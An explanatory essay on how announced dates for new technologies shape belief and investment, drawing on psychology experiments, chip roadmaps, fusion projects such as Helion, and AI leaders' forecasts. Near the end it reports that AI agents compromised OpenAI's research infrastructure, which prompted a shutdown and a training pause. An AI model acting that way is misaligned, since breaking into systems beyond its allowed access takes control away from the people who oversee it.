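People who hear a predicted date for a transformative technology usually get no feedback on it for years. They can look up the speaker's earlier predictions, but this takes time, much as participants in the experiment had to give up lottery tickets to get feedback. On this evidence, a speaker who sounds certain in 2026 about 2030 will benefit from sounding certain for most of those four years, and fewer listeners will check their record than if they had sounded unsure.

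Even when a predicted date proves wrong, the speaker may escape blame. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked participants to compare a confident person with a cautious one as a potential collaborator or adviser. Some of the confident people stated their confidence, while others showed it through their voice and posture. Participants at first preferred both kinds to the cautious person. After learning how badly the confident people had performed, they rated those who had stated their confidence below the cautious person, but still preferred those who had shown it only through voice and posture.

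Tenney and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. Speaking loudly does not commit anyone to a probability such as 70% or 95%, or even make clear what they are sure about. When the experimenters tied a confident manner to a specific claim that could turn out false, it too became a liability. If real audiences react as these participants did, a chief executive risks more by saying "90% by the end of 2027" than by talking with visible enthusiasm about "the next few years". Such audiences penalise the speakers whose forecasts are precise enough to score.

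Punishment may not make advisers more careful either. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, asked 216 online workers to predict the direction of ten stocks in turn and say how sure they were. Some answered privately. Others acted as advisers, who showed their confidence to a client and earned a raffle ticket whenever the client paid to see a prediction. The client was really a program that, after the first round, became less likely to pay advisers the more confident they had been in a wrong prediction.

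Participants were overconfident on average. They were 81% sure of their predictions but right only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The advisers were more overconfident than the private predictors by about a third of a standard deviation, and they were still more overconfident in the tenth round, although the program had penalised them throughout. Private predictors became less overconfident after a mistake and advisers did not, but this difference between the groups was inconclusive. The advisers also got little useful feedback, because the program's decisions were partly random, as a real client's might be.

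In further experiments, advisers stated more confidence than they privately held when they knew that others would judge their competence and when looking competent benefited them. Van Zant concluded that they did this deliberately, and not out of self-deception or a wish to be helpful. This is some of the clearest laboratory evidence for the promotional explanation, though it concerns stated confidence rather than predicted dates.

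### Holding on to a stated answer

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tested whether people stick to an answer because they have already given it. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, 101 students judged which of three lines matched another in length, after what appeared to be other students had all given the same wrong answer. Before hearing the others, some participants wrote down their own judgment on a sheet they signed and expected to hand in, on a sheet they would throw away, or on a pad they wiped clean before anyone could see it.

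Students who had written nothing gave in to the group most often, followed by those who had used the erasable pad, and then those who had written on paper. Signing the paper and expecting to hand it in made little difference, so much of the resistance did not depend on an audience. A forecaster may therefore be reluctant to give up a date they have written down but never shown to anyone.

The group in this experiment was wrong, so the students who stuck to their first answer were usually right. Their commitment protected them from bad evidence. It would also protect a forecaster whose date everyone mocks for no good reason, but it becomes harmful when the later evidence is good.

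In *Information Processing and Commitment*, the economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann asked participants to estimate a quantity and gave them useful information along the way. Participants who had to state an estimate before the information arrived used it less than those who gave only a final answer. The early statement seems to have caused the difference, since both groups had access to the same information.

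In *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, Falk and Zimmermann suggest why people might deliberately stay consistent. Skilled people tend to get good information from the start, so they have less need to change their answers. An audience that cannot yet check the answer may therefore treat a change as a sign of low skill.

A made-up example shows how strongly consistency can signal skill. Half of all forecasters are skilled and receive evidence that points the right way 90% of the time. The other half receive evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. Each forecaster is asked twice whether X will arrive by 2030, and each time honestly reports what their latest piece of evidence suggests. A skilled forecaster gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and an unskilled one with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Someone who gives the same answer twice therefore has a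 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.52) = 61% chance of being skilled, compared with 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) = 27% for someone who changes their answer.

The forecaster who changed their mind already looks much worse, even though nobody yet knows whether X will arrive. A forecaster who foresees this will repeat the first answer regardless of new evidence, and the audience can then no longer judge skill from repetition. In Falk and Zimmermann's experiments, observers valued consistency, and participants behaved more consistently as a result. The damage to a speaker's reputation could be part of the penalty for moving a date in the earlier model.

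The reasoning depends on an audience that sees the answers but not the evidence. If the forecaster had said in 2026 that a particular test result would add two years to their timeline, and that result then came in, changing the date would show that they were following their own rule, so the sign of low skill would be refusing to change it.

Investing money can also tie people to an earlier choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* describes the design of the standard experiment, a 1976 study by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. Staw asked 240 undergraduates to make imaginary investment decisions for a company. Half chose which of two divisions would receive research money, and the other half learned that someone else had already chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done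 badly, and asked them all to divide a further $20 million between the two divisions.

Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million. The other three groups gave it about $8 million to $10 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that people put in more money to show they had been right the first time. This behaviour is called escalation of commitment.

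But students who had picked the division presumably thought it was the better one, whereas some of those who had inherited the choice would have picked the other. People may keep funding a failing project because they still believe in it. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* lists liking the original option as a cause of escalation, alongside personal responsibility for it, and notes that hardly any experiments have tested responsibility with real consequences. Similarly, a founder who raises more money after missing a date may be defending their reputation, or may think the original reasons for expecting success still hold.

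### Early dates that people believe

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55 or 56 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

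Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had named this tendency the planning fallacy. People expect their own project to go roughly to plan, even when they know that similar projects usually ran late. In other experiments in the same paper, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked people to think aloud while predicting. Participants talked mainly about how the work ahead would go and seldom about earlier projects. When reminded of past delays, they blamed unusual circumstances. The bias disappeared among participants who had to connect their past experience with the current prediction.

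Asking for probabilities did not solve the problem. *It's About Time* (1995), by the same three psychologists, describes students who gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure to finish an academic project. Of these students, 13% had finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third. A founder who honestly offers a full distribution of dates may still put every part of it too early.

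The students had no investors and little to gain from an early date, so a sincere mistake is enough to produce one. In *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions* (1997), Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald added a motive by offering people money for finishing a task quickly. People who received the offer made more optimistic predictions and thought less about how long similar tasks had taken them before. Those with the most to gain from finishing early may therefore also be the most sincere in expecting to do so.

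Speaking to an audience may also make predictions more optimistic. In *The Social Implications of Planning* (2006), Mark Pezzo, Stephanie Pezzo and Eric Stone found that people made more optimistic predictions to another person than anonymously. If the anonymous predictions are closer to what people believe, some of the optimism they express to others is for show.

The planning fallacy explains only some early dates. In the 1994 experiments, observers who predicted when other people would finish expected them to take too long. A laboratory head who predicts their own laboratory's breakthrough is in the same position as the thesis writers, but an outside researcher is an observer and, on this evidence, should if anything predict too late a date. The planning fallacy also cannot explain forecasts that turned out too cautious, as the 2020 Metaculus forecast for general AI now appears to have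 been.

An early date may be useful even if it is wrong, because it may make people work faster. Buehler, Johanna Peetz and Griffin tested this in *Finishing on Time* (2010). They used arbitrary starting points to nudge participants towards earlier or later predictions, then recorded when they finished. On tasks that people did in one sitting, those who predicted an earlier finish did finish earlier. On tasks that took several steps over a longer period, as building a fusion reactor does, the prediction had much less effect. This was probably because there were more chances for something else to get in the way.

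Deadlines have a stronger effect when they carry a penalty. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch paid 60 students to proofread three texts and fined them for each day they were late. Students with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors and had the shortest delays. Those who set their own deadlines did less well, and those with a single deadline at the end did worst. So self-imposed deadlines with penalties can improve people's work, although an outsider may choose better dates. But the students already knew how to proofread, and a deadline cannot supply the new ideas that other work may depend on.

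### Students and founders

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers, and most could win no more than a few dollars or a place in a prize draw. The theses, which took weeks, were among the longer tasks in this literature. A founder may have several hundred employees and most of their own wealth depending on a date years away, and may repeat that date in dozens of interviews before anyone can check it.

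Laboratory results do not settle whether larger stakes would make people more careful or give them more reason to defend a mistake. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) suggests that behaviour may not stay the same. Laboratory studies generally find that people give advice too little weight, but contestants on a television game show, who were playing in public and for more money, gave it relatively high weight. They were also more likely to ask for advice as the stakes rose, though their estimates hardly improved.

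A founder's audience also differs from the participants who rated advisers. Venture capitalists hear hundreds of pitches and can make a founder explain the date, while newspaper readers may see only the headline. In the experiments on certainty, people responded to an adviser they had just met, and the experiments on commitment mostly followed one person over one decision. Neither covers a date that loses caveats as it passes from a founder to a reporter and then into another company's budget. Nobody has yet randomly assigned founders to name a year for a technology or give no date, and then compared what they believed, what they told people and how readily they changed their minds.

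## How expected dates became requirements in earlier technologies

Sociologists have followed particular technologies for years, reading the plans and funding applications in which people wrote down what they expected. Their field, the sociology of expectations, treats predictions as tools for getting a technology built. These sociologists constantly use the word "promise", but Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, points out that they mostly mean potential, as in "a promising field", rather than the obligation that a promise creates in everyday English. Nerlich was writing after a scholar had accused the climate researcher David Keith of promising that geoengineering would be cheap and easy, and Keith was not sure what promise the scholar meant.

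People can therefore make a promise in the sociologists' sense without committing themselves. The field's main claim is that such promises often become commitments anyway.

### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people turn promises about a technology into requirements. First, someone describes a technology that doesn't exist yet and what it could do. Engineers, managers and funders then see a place for themselves in that future. Van Lente wrote, "By sketching a future, others will find reasons to participate" (quoted in Pollock and Williams, 2010, *The business of expectations*).

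The participants then divide up the work. One laboratory takes the materials and another the manufacturing, and a ministry or head office provides a budget that lets them work for some years without making a profit. In return they have to deliver something, so they turn the vague picture into specifications with dates. People outside the project then begin to plan on it. A supplier builds a factory, or a competitor starts its own version to avoid falling behind. By this stage the technology is no longer optional, and anyone who proposes dropping it has to say what will happen to everyone else's plans, even if nobody has yet shown that it will work.

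Van Lente studied this in a research project at the Dutch chemicals company AKZO, in the growth of membrane technology as a field, and in the worldwide race for high-definition television. Viewers created little of the demand for high-definition television. In 1986, Japan proposed an analogue system developed by its public broadcaster as the world standard. European governments and manufacturers started work on their own system, HD-MAC, largely to avoid depending on Japan's. They abandoned it in 1993, after American companies had shown that digital television was feasible.

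According to the summary in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021), promises within van Lente's projects justified the work, drew in people and money, and gave participants a shared script of who would do what. A date seems to matter most for the script. Suppliers have no particular reason to start now if they hear only that a technology is coming, but a launch date five years away lets them work out when to order the machines.

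In 2006 van Lente, Borup, Brown and Konrad brought such studies together in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. They called expectations performative because stating one helps to bring about what it describes, by attracting allies and creating obligations among them. They also discussed a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie had found among people working on missile guidance. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how uncertain the figures were, and the most confident people were those who were committed to the missiles but had no part in producing the figures. If predicted dates follow the same pattern, a date can lose its caveats between the laboratory and the budget office without anyone meaning to mislead.

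Many promises never become requirements. Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, argues that a promise needs both legitimacy and credibility. It is legitimate if the technology would solve a problem that people accept as serious and urgent, and credible if they believe the technology can work, which depends on the speaker's record and on support from specialists. Joly and Le Renard add that the two conditions conflict, because credibility builds on experience while legitimacy rests on the claim to be radically new. Promoters have handled this by telling different audiences different things. In Joly's example, they presented genetically modified crops to investors as a revolution and to worried members of the public as a continuation of ordinary plant breeding.

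An early date adds legitimacy by creating urgency, especially if a rival country might get there first. It can add credibility if it seems to follow from a trend. Joly notes that calling a trend a "law", as with Moore's law of computer chips, makes it look inescapable, although people have to work to keep it going.

Joly also worries that technologies without early funding don't improve, so ten years later the favoured technology looks better partly because it received the money. Joly thinks this happened when funders favoured genetically modified crops over farming methods based on ecology. Nobody can check whether the neglected methods would have been better.

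The sociologist Jens Beckert argues in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that even experienced investors have little choice but to act on such uncertain claims. They can't calculate the odds of something unprecedented from past cases, so they pick an imagined future and act as if it will happen. Beckert calls these fictional expectations, though they aren't necessarily false. Novelists and their readers know that the story is invented, but an entrepreneur needs investors to put money into a story as though it were true. A named year probably helps because investors can enter it in a spreadsheet, whatever the grounds for it.

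Some companies sell expectations. Pollock and Williams studied Gartner, a firm whose analysts assess information technology and predict how it will develop. In one case, an English council was buying software to manage its dealings with residents and favoured a small supplier. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the supplier, and one of them advised against its proposal. The supplier objected that Gartner had no category for what it sold. Another analyst then met the supplier and was impressed, but the council still rejected it. Gartner's view of how this kind of software would develop had become a condition for selling it.

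Gartner's predictions of specific dates could have much less force. In 1996, the firm predicted that distance learning would be mainstream on 80% of campuses by 2001. About ten years later, at a conference that one of the researchers attended, a Gartner analyst showed this prediction among some old slides and asked the audience of more than 200 people whether it had come true. Very few raised a hand. A few more did when the analyst asked how many had courses that were partly online. The analyst then went on to the next slide, and nobody in the audience seems to have held the missed date against Gartner.

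Other failures have done more harm. *A Sociology of Expectations* describes cases in which unmet expectations severely damaged the credibility of whole professions and industries, and Joly mentions that disappointments in gene therapy led American regulators to look critically at biotechnology in general. Pollock and Williams think accountability explains part of the difference. Some predictions are so distant and heavily qualified that nobody can be blamed when they fail, while short-term assessments are easy to check. On that view, a date hardens into a commitment most easily if it is near enough to check and other people's plans depend on it.

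### Chips on a schedule

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in the magazine *Electronics* that the most economical number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years and predicted 65,000 components by 1975, which is about what ten doublings give when starting from about 64 (64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536).

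The forecast proved largely accurate, but in 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, changed it. Some of the growth had come from engineers using space on the chip more efficiently, and there was little unused space left. Moore now expected the number of components to double about every two years from around 1980, instead of every year. Over a decade, that reduces the growth from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32. The revision did not harm Moore's reputation. He had given a technical reason for it, and the industry had no common plan that depended on the old rate.

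In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, brought together experts from companies, universities and government to plan the next fifteen years. Their 1994 roadmap scheduled a new generation of chips every three years, with the smallest features shrinking from 0.35 micrometres in 1995 to 0.25 in 1998 and 0.18 in 2001. Experts from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined at the end of the 1990s, and the plan became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

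For each generation, the roadmap listed what printing machines, materials and testing equipment would have to achieve. It labelled these tables "technology requirements", which is van Lente's argument almost word for word. It marked an entry in red if nobody yet knew how to manufacture what the entry described. A supplier who found a red entry for 2007 knew what customers would want to buy that year, and knew that every competitor had read the same table. The roadmap carried a notice that it was for technology assessment only, without regard to commercial considerations, but companies still used it to plan their research.

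The chip industry had good reason to want a shared date. A chip factory uses hundreds of machines and materials from different companies, and a new printing machine is useless if the light-sensitive coating it needs is two years late. Without a common schedule, each supplier risks finishing early and waiting for the others.

Chipmakers then tried to get ahead of the schedule, because a company could profit by having 0.18-micrometre chips before 2001, when everyone expected them. The 1997 roadmap moved that generation up to 1999, and chipmakers started producing it at about that time. The economist Dale Jorgenson later put the shift from three-year to two-year product cycles in 1995 and linked it to a faster fall in chip prices. Moore said in the 1990s that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with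 it. Van Lente's thesis gives the same explanation, though Pollock and Williams stress that neither van Lente nor MacKenzie thought belief in a prediction was enough to produce a technology.

A chipmaker that fell behind had to compete against better chips with older ones. Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process around 2016 but did not sell chips made with it in volume until 2019, and it lost its manufacturing lead to TSMC of Taiwan. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but by the end of 2018 only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still trying to make them.

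Equipment makers could lose money even when they were on time. In the late 1990s they developed machines for larger, 300-millimetre silicon wafers on a schedule the chipmakers wanted, but the chipmakers then postponed their orders during a downturn. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC called for a move to 450-millimetre wafers, with the first production lines planned for 2012. Suppliers were reluctant to pay for another transition, and the 450-millimetre wafers never went into production.

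Chipmakers were more successful when they funded the work themselves. They badly needed machines that print chips using extreme ultraviolet light, which were years behind schedule. In 2012 the same three companies agreed to give ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, about €1.4 billion for research and also bought shares in it. Samsung began using the machines for mass production in 2018, TSMC in 2019 and Intel in 2023.

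The semiconductor industry couldn't meet every target it had scheduled. Its 2001 roadmap projected that the fastest circuits on a chip would run at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010. Most processors sold in 2010 ran at 2 to 4 gigahertz, because faster ones would have overheated. But the number of components on a chip kept rising at close to the planned rate. The same experts made both projections for the same companies, so a lack of coordination can't explain why only one was met.

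### A ten-year plan for thinking machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its Fifth Generation computer project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The first four generations of computers had relied on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense integrated circuits. The fifth generation would draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The planners wanted these machines to perform between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second within ten years, and hoped for translation software with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

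In April 1982 the ministry opened ICOT, a research institute for the project, under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi. It divided the work into three stages, lasting three, four and three years.

Other governments acted before they knew how the first stage would go. Britain started its Alvey Programme in 1983, with £350 million from government and industry. In the same year the US defence research agency DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. American computer companies set up a joint research company, and Congress relaxed competition law in 1984 to reduce the legal risk of such cooperation. The European Community launched its own programme, ESPRIT. In their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned American readers that Japan could take over the computer industry.

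These governments could justify funding their own programmes without believing the Japanese dates. Suppose, for illustration, that a government gave the Japanese project a 10% chance of success and thought that success would cost its own industry £10 billion. If a domestic programme would prevent the whole loss, the government could justify spending up to £1 billion on it. Officials probably never did this calculation, and companies that wanted research money had an incentive to encourage the alarm.

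ICOT finished its ten years in 1992, having spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million. It had built experimental machines with hundreds of processors and measured their speed at more than 100 million inferences a second, the lower end of the target. The ministry offered the software free to anyone, but few wanted it. The chip industry's steady progress had improved general-purpose computers so quickly that customers had little use for special inference machines. Reliable translation was still far away. Fuchi maintained that outsiders had expected much more than the researchers had set out to do. This is partly fair, although the translation target came from the planners' own report.

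The project therefore ended on schedule without achieving most of the results that had made the date interesting. The ministry could make sure that money arrived and that each stage ended on time, but it could not control what customers would buy or how long it would take to find a method of translation that worked.

### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the sun. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control it within two decades. As time has passed, the predicted dates have mostly moved later. ITER, in France, is an international experimental reactor that will not supply electricity. Under the plan its members adopted in 2006, it was due to produce its first plasma (the hot gas in which fusion happens) in 2016. In July 2024 its managers proposed to start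 research operations in 2034 and to use the fuel mixture intended for power plants in 2039.

Supporters of fusion reply that governments never provided the funding that the early dates assumed. In a 1976 plan, the US Energy Research and Development Administration estimated that a demonstration reactor could run by about 1990 with maximum effort or by about 2005 with a moderate programme, but that the lowest level of funding would never lead to one. Congress funded fusion near or below that lowest level for most of the following decades. People who cite 1990 as a failed prediction leave out that it assumed maximum effort.

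Pesch (2019) observes in *Democracy versus innovation* that when a technology disappoints, its promoters typically blame a lack of money or too much legislation. The 1976 planners, by contrast, warned in advance that a lack of money could cause delays. But money has not been the only obstacle. The US government paid billions of dollars for the National Ignition Facility in California, whose scientists aimed by 2012 to get more energy out of a fuel pellet than their lasers put in. They succeeded in December 2022. ITER's delays came partly from defective components and the difficulty of coordinating seven members, so physics does not account for all of them.

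Helion Energy, a start-up near Seattle, did something new by putting a date in a sales contract. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* traces the company to a small research firm where two employees looked for private money because federal support was shrinking. In May 2023, before it had generated any electricity, Helion agreed to sell Microsoft power from its first plant. Helion (2023) announced that the plant would be online by 2028 and that the company was aiming for at least 50 megawatts after a year of increasing output.

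Gordon (2023), in *Microsoft agrees to buy power from a Sam Altman–backed nuclear fusion startup*, reported that Helion would owe Microsoft a financial penalty if it did not provide the 50 megawatts within a year. NEI Magazine quotes Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, as calling the deal a real purchase agreement with penalties for failing to deliver. However, Fox Business' *Microsoft signs historic agreement with Helion Energy to buy fusion power* reported that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the penalty is large enough to make the date strong evidence of what Helion believed.

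The advantages of the date are easier to see. On the day of the announcement, Kirtley wrote that Helion had more than 25 open positions and invited readers to apply. Nearly every other fusion developer was aiming for the 2030s or later. In *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, Neuhauser (2026) thinks Helion's bold claims helped it raise $1.5 billion.

The table below lists Helion's later statements, taken from its announcement and from reports by Neuhauser, S&P Global (*Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant*, 2025), Fortune (2026) and Heatmap (*What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants*, 2026). Net electricity means that the machine produces more electricity than it consumes.

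| When | Polaris, the prototype | Orion, the power plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Net electricity as soon as 2024 | |
| May 2023 | | Online by 2028, with 50 megawatts or more after a year |
| July 2025 | Electricity later in 2025 | Electricity for Microsoft in 2028 |
| February 2026 | | First electricity to the grid in 2028, an "aggressive milestone" |
| September 2026 | Some electricity from fusion, not necessarily net | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power no earlier than 2029 or 2030 |
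| November 2026 | | Full power by the end of 2030 |

Helion has kept its 2028 date but changed what has to happen by then. In 2023 it said its fusion plant would begin producing electricity by 2028. Its web page *The world's first fusion power plant* now describes the 2023 agreement as one to begin "initial operations" in 2028, and Neuhauser found no definition of that phrase. Helion executive Jackie Siebens told a conference in summer 2026 that the Microsoft contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether that includes supplying any electricity, and Microsoft declined to comment.

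The delay to full power is smaller than it looks. If the plant had come online at the end of 2028 and taken a year to reach 50 megawatts, it would have reached full power at the end of 2029, one year before the new date. Siebens's remark that "in no universe" would the plant reach 50 megawatts in 2028 is consistent with the 2023 announcement, which allowed a year to reach full power. The vaguer wording about 2028 is the more important change, because Helion could now meet its 2028 date without generating power.

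By the earlier reasoning about speakers who need to keep raising money, admitting a delay in 2026 should have hurt Helion's fundraising. But it raised $465 million in June at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*, reported that it added $35 million in September, a week after Neuhauser's article. Evidently some investors accepted a later date, or had agreed to invest before hearing of it. They may also have cared more about whether the machine would work at all. Two physicists published papers in 2026 that cast doubt on this, and one of them, Timothée Nicolas, told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed wrong by orders of magnitude. Helion replies that its design recovers energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the fuel cools.

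Helion is building the plant before it has settled the design. In February it had not begun to assemble Orion's reactor. In May GeekWire described a small new test machine that Helion hoped to have running by the end of the summer, which would leave about two years to use the results. By November Kirtley was asking Congress to extend a tax credit for clean manufacturing, and Heatmap's reporter judged that even the 2030 date depended heavily on more government support. If the plant is late again, Helion will be able to give the kind of explanation Pesch describes, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is the real reason.

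### Who controls the outcome

Chipmakers relied on the roadmap's dates and had most of the means to meet them. They could hire the engineers, place the orders and pay a supplier that was running late. Each company's effort made it safer for the others to invest. People can make a date come true this way when they know roughly what needs doing and the main danger is that others won't do their part on time.

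Joly and Le Renard describe a less famous example, a French government plan to raise maize yields by a third and the area planted from 300,000 to 372,000 hectares between 1948 and 1952. Officials backed hybrid seed, which American farmers already used. Marshall Plan money paid for imported seed, and a new growers' association organised production in France. The planners still had to persuade farmers, and plant breeders needed most of the 1950s to produce good varieties for French conditions, but hybrid maize was already known to be possible.

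In fusion, more money and earlier orders can speed up the construction of a machine, but the plasma may still lose heat faster than the designers expected. Helion can schedule permits, buildings and a grid connection. It says it has made progress on these, and still says it will have them ready in 2028. Helion's *Newsroom* lists a regulatory milestone in June 2026, and construction of the generator building began that year. But the company has postponed or stopped specifying the electricity, which depends on physics that nobody has yet demonstrated.

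People can make some advances in a technology arrive on schedule but can only guess when others will. Chip designers learned this when they got the extra components they expected but not the clock speeds. The Fifth Generation planners had a further problem, because even a machine delivered on time had to compete with whatever others had built in the meantime.

### Missing comparisons

This evidence comes from a handful of cases that nobody picked at random. Writers remember promises that came true spectacularly, like Moore's, or that failed in public, like Tesla's dates for self-driving cars and early AI researchers' predictions. They forget thousands of other dated predictions, like the one about distance learning. If most dates never become requirements, famous cases will make the process look much more common than it is. Joly and Le Renard say their four French cases are meant to identify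 patterns and do not amount to a comparison. Pollock and Williams complain that scholars can tell successful expectations from failed ones only with hindsight.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the date. Moore found the doubling in data from before 1965, when nobody could have been following Moore's law. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined 62 technologies, including chemicals and energy equipment, and found that costs often fell at a roughly steady percentage rate each year. Few of those industries had anything like the chip roadmap. Components might have kept shrinking at a similar pace anyway, because smaller ones were cheaper to make and customers wanted them.

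ASML's customers paid for a specific machine because it was late for a specific generation of chips, and British officials designed the Alvey Programme in direct response to the Tokyo conference. These actions are good evidence that dates and plans changed particular decisions, but weaker evidence that they changed when the technology arrived, since companies might have made similar investments a year or two later anyway. Chip generations came faster after the first roadmaps, which fits the idea that shared dates helped, but competition between chipmakers was also growing in those years.

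A better study would start with every dated announcement in an industry, including the forgotten ones, and record, before the result is known, who made plans around each date. Helion's case at least meets the second condition, because its original date, the changes in wording and the physicists' objections are all on record two years before the end of 2028.

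## Dates announced by AI company leaders since 2024

Since 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok chatbot, have each said when AI would match or beat people at important kinds of work. Some of those dates have already come, while Helion still has until the end of 2028 to start its power plant. The three men made their predictions on camera or in writing, so anyone can compare their words with the headlines that followed and with what they said later.

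### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave dates for two of its internal research goals. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026. These would be AI systems that use a lot of computing power to speed up human researchers' work. By March 2028, it planned to have an automated AI researcher that could complete larger projects on its own. Altman then repeated both dates and called them "plausible".

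OpenAI had completed its restructuring the same day. A nonprofit foundation kept control, but the business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission as well as shareholders. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, noted that this opened new ways to raise capital. Altman told viewers that the company had committed about $1.4 trillion over many years to computing infrastructure, and would need "much more than this" if Pachocki's research succeeded.

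A date for an automated researcher gives investors a reason to pay for data centres in advance. Altman said he announced one because the public had an interest in knowing the company's plans, and both explanations could be true.

Neither man gave a probability, but both said the dates might be wrong. Pachocki said "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", and Altman said, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." At other times they sounded surer. Pachocki said he believed the intern was "actually quite close", and Altman, discussing spending, said he thought the research would come to fruition. From these remarks, one viewer could reasonably have put the chance of success at 40% and another at 80%.

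Asked by a viewer when AGI would arrive, Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that it was more useful to set and define a goal for March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* still had "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028" in its headline. Bellan's headline changed "plausible" to "will have", and The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported the dates better, describing them as an aim and quoting Altman's post on X, "We may totally fail at this goal". Altman had also expressed this uncertainty aloud, so it was easy to find.

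On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, observed that the figure measures time, not results, though it may sound like three additional researchers for each human one. A researcher who left four agents running in parallel for 6.2 hours would use 24.8 agent-hours, or 3.1 agent-workdays, even if all four produced nothing useful.

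The figure does show how quickly researchers adopted the agents. Before June 2026, the agents ran for less total time than the researchers worked. By August, the median researcher (ranked by agent use) was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000.

OpenAI's figures on completed tasks are closer to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and left out unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The definition also includes tasks that take a few days.

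Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged its own results. Gear Live thought the figures were probably accurate, but nobody outside the company can check them.

The objection is weaker if OpenAI fixed the definition early. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the intern in March as handling tasks that would take a person a few days, so OpenAI did not invent that standard in September to fit its results. But in October 2025 Pachocki had defined the interns by their effect on research, saying that they would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". An agent can finish a three-day task without speeding up research much if checking its work then takes people two days. As evidence that research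 had sped up, OpenAI offered mainly the impression among many of its staff that the tools were helping, along with counts of code and experiments that it admitted were hard to interpret.

The need for intervention matters less, because human interns also need supervision, as Gear Live acknowledged, and the definition allows for it. OpenAI probably built something that can fairly be called a "research intern", but "automated" is a stretch for a system that so often needs help with a day's work.

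Reporters were more careful about OpenAI's claim to have created an automated research intern than they had been about the forecast. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". Engadget's headline, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, attributed the claim to the company, and the article quoted Altman's word "plausible" from the year before.

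In the September announcement, OpenAI also restated its second date, saying it was making "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It did not repeat its warning that the date might be quite wrong, but it added that it would slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough.

OpenAI had recently done something similar. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The September date, less than two months away, evidently did not prevent the pause. But the pause may not have threatened the date much, since the company's success rates covered January to July and researchers could keep using existing agents.

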